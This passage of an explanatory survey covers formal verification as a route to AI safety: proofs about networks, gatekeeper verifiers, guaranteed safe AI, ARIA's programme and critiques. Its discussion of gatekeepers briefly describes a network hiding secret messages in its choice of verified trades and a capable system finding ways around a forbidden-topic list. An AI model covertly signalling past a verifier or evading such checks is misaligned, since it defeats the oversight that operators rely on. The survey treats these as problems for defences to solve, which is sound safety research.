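where *K* is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 102 after ten. For the story model, the bound is useful within some single layers but worthless for the whole model.

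Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts on average for about 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate. The higher share makes the proof's simplifying assumption more realistic, but the researchers still don't expect a meaningful bound for the full model.

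In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead used verifiers to check explanations. Interpretability researchers often study a replacement for part of a model, trained to imitate that part using features people can recognise. For each layer of the language model GPT-2, they bounded how much the replacement can differ from the original when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest.

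These bounds do not combine into a theorem about GPT-2 as a whole. The verifier could not propagate the set of altered sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set of inputs at each layer from examples. A proof that starts from such a set does not cover sentences whose internal values fall outside it.

Other groups have automated parts of the work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find small circuits that provably agree with a network over a whole region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), that method and compact proofs both still work only on small models. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an automated research system produced Lean-checked theorems about how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to represent certain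 functions. These theorems concern what such a transformer could compute, so they don't establish what a trained one does.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes changing the model instead, for example by replacing part of its attention with a readable program. The resulting guarantees cover chosen circuits on a specified set of inputs.

### Would better explanations let verification scale?

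The main reason for optimism is the result for lists of 20 numbers, where a little knowledge of the network replaced an impossible computation with one that took two minutes. However, the networks were tiny, and their tasks have exact mathematical answers, so nobody had to argue about the specification. Agents could probably take over much of the proof writing, as they have for software, but they would still need an explanation of how the network works that is accurate enough to give a useful bound.

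Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can scale to larger models, and say that much depends on whether interpretability can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has published a set of hard test cases in *AlgZoo*. These are networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, fewer than the transformers that find the largest of four numbers have. ARC expects that networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy to understand before people can fully understand models with billions.

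Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with structureless noise may be to estimate how errors typically combine instead of proving a worst-case bound. ARC is pursuing such estimates. It conjectures that a method that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Low probability estimation* reports that in experiments on transformers with one to four layers, the best sampling methods still did better than methods that used the models' internals.

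## Proposals to require proofs of safety from whole AI systems

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large trained network will do. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the network unverified and acting on its output only if a proof shows that doing so is safe. The data gate does something similar for a single property, the number of bytes an agent sends. The proposals also cover properties as broad as never helping anyone make a biological weapon.

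### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proofs of safety are the only sure way for people to control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. They note that a proof takes little computation to check, whoever found it. One checker for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, so people can use its proofs without trusting it. This holds only if the checker is correct, and two checkers accepted the bogus Collatz disproof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write programs and proofs, but not the checker.

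They also assume that AI can find the proofs. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but dividing a goal into parts makes the search much shorter. If each half of a proof has 2^50 candidates, a program that tries the halves separately needs at most 2^51 attempts, while one that tries whole proofs may need 2^100. In 2023, the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was a system that proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems, and they acknowledged that AI could not yet verify programs on the scale they needed. The agents that worked on SymCrypt and Signal have since made the assumption look sound.

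The remaining premise is that machines can be built to act only when given a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the check into hardware. A GPU would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the GPU's specification, and a DNA synthesiser would make nothing without such a proof. A terrorist who used AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus would then have to pass a check at every stage. If sensors detected tampering, the device's cryptographic keys would be erased. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

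This is the weakest premise, because it depends on politics as well as engineering. A terrorist could use a synthesiser without the check, so every manufacturer would have to include it. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected the programs that carry proofs to be ordinary code extracted from trained networks using interpretability, but researchers can so far explain only very small networks well enough to do this. The argument does not require this extraction, however. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" between a network and the world. The network may compute anything, but it must supply both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification.

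Tegmark and Omohundro support the claim that this is the *only* path with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of some axioms has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful AI may find. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. Trying every input to the network that picks the largest of 20 numbers would be such a proof. A violation may be just as hard for an attacker to find.

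Omohundro later made the more defensible claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that AI models found a serious bug that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this idea into a more general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

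- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. The verifier must at least be able to stop after a finite time and report how much it has not yet covered. Ordinary tests do not count as a strong verifier.

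The framework's verifier works on the model of the world and the proposed action, both of which may be far simpler than the network that chose the action. The framework does not require anyone to verify the AI system's parameters. Ammann, a contributor to the framework, agrees with critics that large models are intractable to reason about directly.

### A battery on a power grid

Suppose a town gets its electricity through one cable that can safely carry 10 megawatts (MW). A neural network trades electricity using a 4-megawatt-hour (MWh) battery, which it charges when prices are low and discharges when they are high. Whenever demand exceeds 10 MW, a simple circuit stops the trading and supplies the excess from the battery.

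The specification is that the cable never carries more than 10 MW during the next 24 hours. The world model describes the battery and makes three assumptions about the town's demand:

- it rises by at most 0.5 MW in any minute;
- it never exceeds 11 MW;
- it exceeds 10 MW for at most two hours in the day.

The model allows any pattern of demand within these limits, rather than predicting when people will switch on their ovens. The proof has to cover every such pattern.

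Each minute, the verifier checks the trade that the network proposes. Let *D* be the current demand in MW, *c* the proposed charging rate, *E* the energy in MWh that the battery would hold after the trade, and *h* the hours of peak demand still possible that day. The verifier allows charging only if

*D* + 0.5 + *c* ≤ 10,

and allows a sale only if

*E* ≥ *h*.

If demand is 9 MW, the network may charge the battery at 0.4 MW, because the load cannot exceed 9.9 MW within the minute. It may not charge the battery at 0.7 MW, because the load could then reach 10.2 MW. If the battery is full and no peak has occurred yet, the network may sell 2 MWh but not 3.

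The proof uses *E* ≥ *h* as its invariant. Trading preserves the invariant because the verifier rejects any sale that would break it. During a peak, the circuit supplies at most 1 MW, so each hour uses at most 1 MWh, while *h* falls by one. Therefore, if the battery starts the day with at least 2 MWh, it never runs out during a peak, whatever the network proposes.

A real grid has many cables, and its model would have to include voltage, frequency and energy losses. Even in this simple example, most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions about demand. Suppose these assumptions have at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing each day, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The guarantee then holds for a whole year with a probability of at least 0.999^365, or about 69%, by a formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give for errors in the model. An engineer could instead assume that demand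 may reach 12 MW. The model would then be wrong less often, but the battery would have to keep all 4 MWh in reserve at the start of the day and could not sell any of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks the world model's assumptions while the system runs, with a backup in case those assumptions fail. In the town, the monitor might detect that a peak has lasted nearly two hours and disconnect factories that have agreed to this in advance. The design resembles the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller backs up a complex one.

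The verifier does not stop the network from sending a secret message through its choice of trades. If 1,000 trades are safe, choosing one of them can convey about 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, for instance the most profitable safe trade with a fixed rule for ties. The network can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But proving that a trade is the best one is much harder than proving that it is safe.

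### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such systems through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has run since mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, designed and directed the programme.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to build tools including a language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and for checking proofs. One group of teams would train AI systems to use these tools, and others would apply them to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for applications.

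Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that ARIA's programme also had the political goal of building a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It later turned to cybersecurity and cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, though the existing projects continued to their planned end.

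The rapid progress also undermined ARIA's political goal of demonstrating a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA now says progress has disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

By early December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In her letter about the call for proposals, Ammann wrote that teams would work in eight-week sprints and that independent attackers would test the results of each sprint. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the award at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The projects are too new to show whether the method works at this scale.

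Developers now design the tools mainly for AI agents to use. Ammann describes a database that can require a proof before it stores a new fact, so that many agents can build on one another's theorems without trusting each other. Other teams are designing ways for people to write and audit specifications.

The change in direction makes the programme more likely to produce something useful by 2027, but it also returns to the kind of problem HACMS worked on. Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Physical systems such as energy and transport remain a later goal.

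### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson criticised both the 2023 argument and the 2024 framework. He mainly argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proofs did not cover a faulty transistor or the physics of landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounted for only a fifth of the risk. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

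Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature cannot predict the temperature, but it may be enough to prove that a machine does not overheat. The limits on the town's demand work the same way. If the model turns out to be wrong, a monitor can switch to the backup. She also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

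In a comment on Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls it "risible" to claim that conservative models can be both sound and useful. He also says that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This second objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. The first is a fair challenge, because the 12 MW assumption shows how a model can be so conservative that it permits nothing worthwhile. Only working examples can show how often this happens.

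Dickson next objects that the most serious threats involve people and biology, which nobody can model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify whether a DNA sequence's risk of harm stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which was much simpler than a human cell. Dickson also argues that a limit on probability would not help much, because even a 1% chance of making a pathogen is unacceptable when malicious users can keep trying.

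The best reply is to prove something narrower. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a permitted list drawn up by a biosafety board. This is far more practical, but more modest than the 2023 paper's claim about designs "provably safe for humans". The board would still have to judge the sequences, including whether someone could join harmless pieces into a dangerous one, because the proof would cover only the machine.

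Ammann defends a more ambitious version. She suggests that to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it does not require simulating a body. She accepts that the check is beyond current abilities. It would also miss other dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin.

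Even a perfect model needs initial conditions, and Dickson doubts that anyone can measure the world well enough to supply them. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a proof can start from a range of conditions instead of an exact one. If the town's battery meter reads 3 MWh but could be wrong by 0.2 MWh, the verifier can assume 2.8 MWh, and the network loses the chance to sell a little energy. This works well for batteries, but the range of possible conditions for a human body may be so wide that it leads to both harmless and fatal outcomes, in which case safety can't be proved.

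Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips, which would help but would themselves need inspection. The problem is easier for software. DeepMind's proof about Signal concerns one compiled file, and anyone with a copy can compare it with that file byte for byte.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

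Dickson concluded that strong guarantees against major AI threats were not near, and that AI would not change this in time. The advances of 2026 have made part of this forecast out of date. Agents can now prove large programs correct for a few dollars per line, so the labour of proof is no longer a good reason to dismiss the proposals, at least for software. But Dickson had expected AI to help with theorem proving. He was more doubtful about models and specifications, where he thought major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all.

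The evidence on world models is mixed. AI agents drafted the model of an ARM processor that DeepMind used for its Signal proof. This is a kind of world model, so AI can help build them without being superintelligent. However, people had designed the processor and documented its instructions, whereas much of the knowledge needed for other models has never been written down. ARIA reports that a team modelling pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its priorities, but notes that suitable world models are still hard to construct. None of the large proofs of 2026 depends on a model of a human body or of how people respond to persuasion.

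Making proofs easier to produce also does not establish whether the town's demand will stay below 11 MW, what the battery's true charge is, or whether a chip matches its design. These questions require measurement, engineering judgement and inspection. An agent can do the arithmetic of the battery proof with almost no effort, but the guarantee for the year stays at 69% unless the assumptions become more reliable.

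Writing correct specifications is also difficult, as it was for Signal. Ammann writes that for a real system this "remains genuinely hard". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable system searches for ways around it.

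Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, which are how most people now use AI, because language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and argues that many separate guarantees of this kind could together cover a lot of valuable work.
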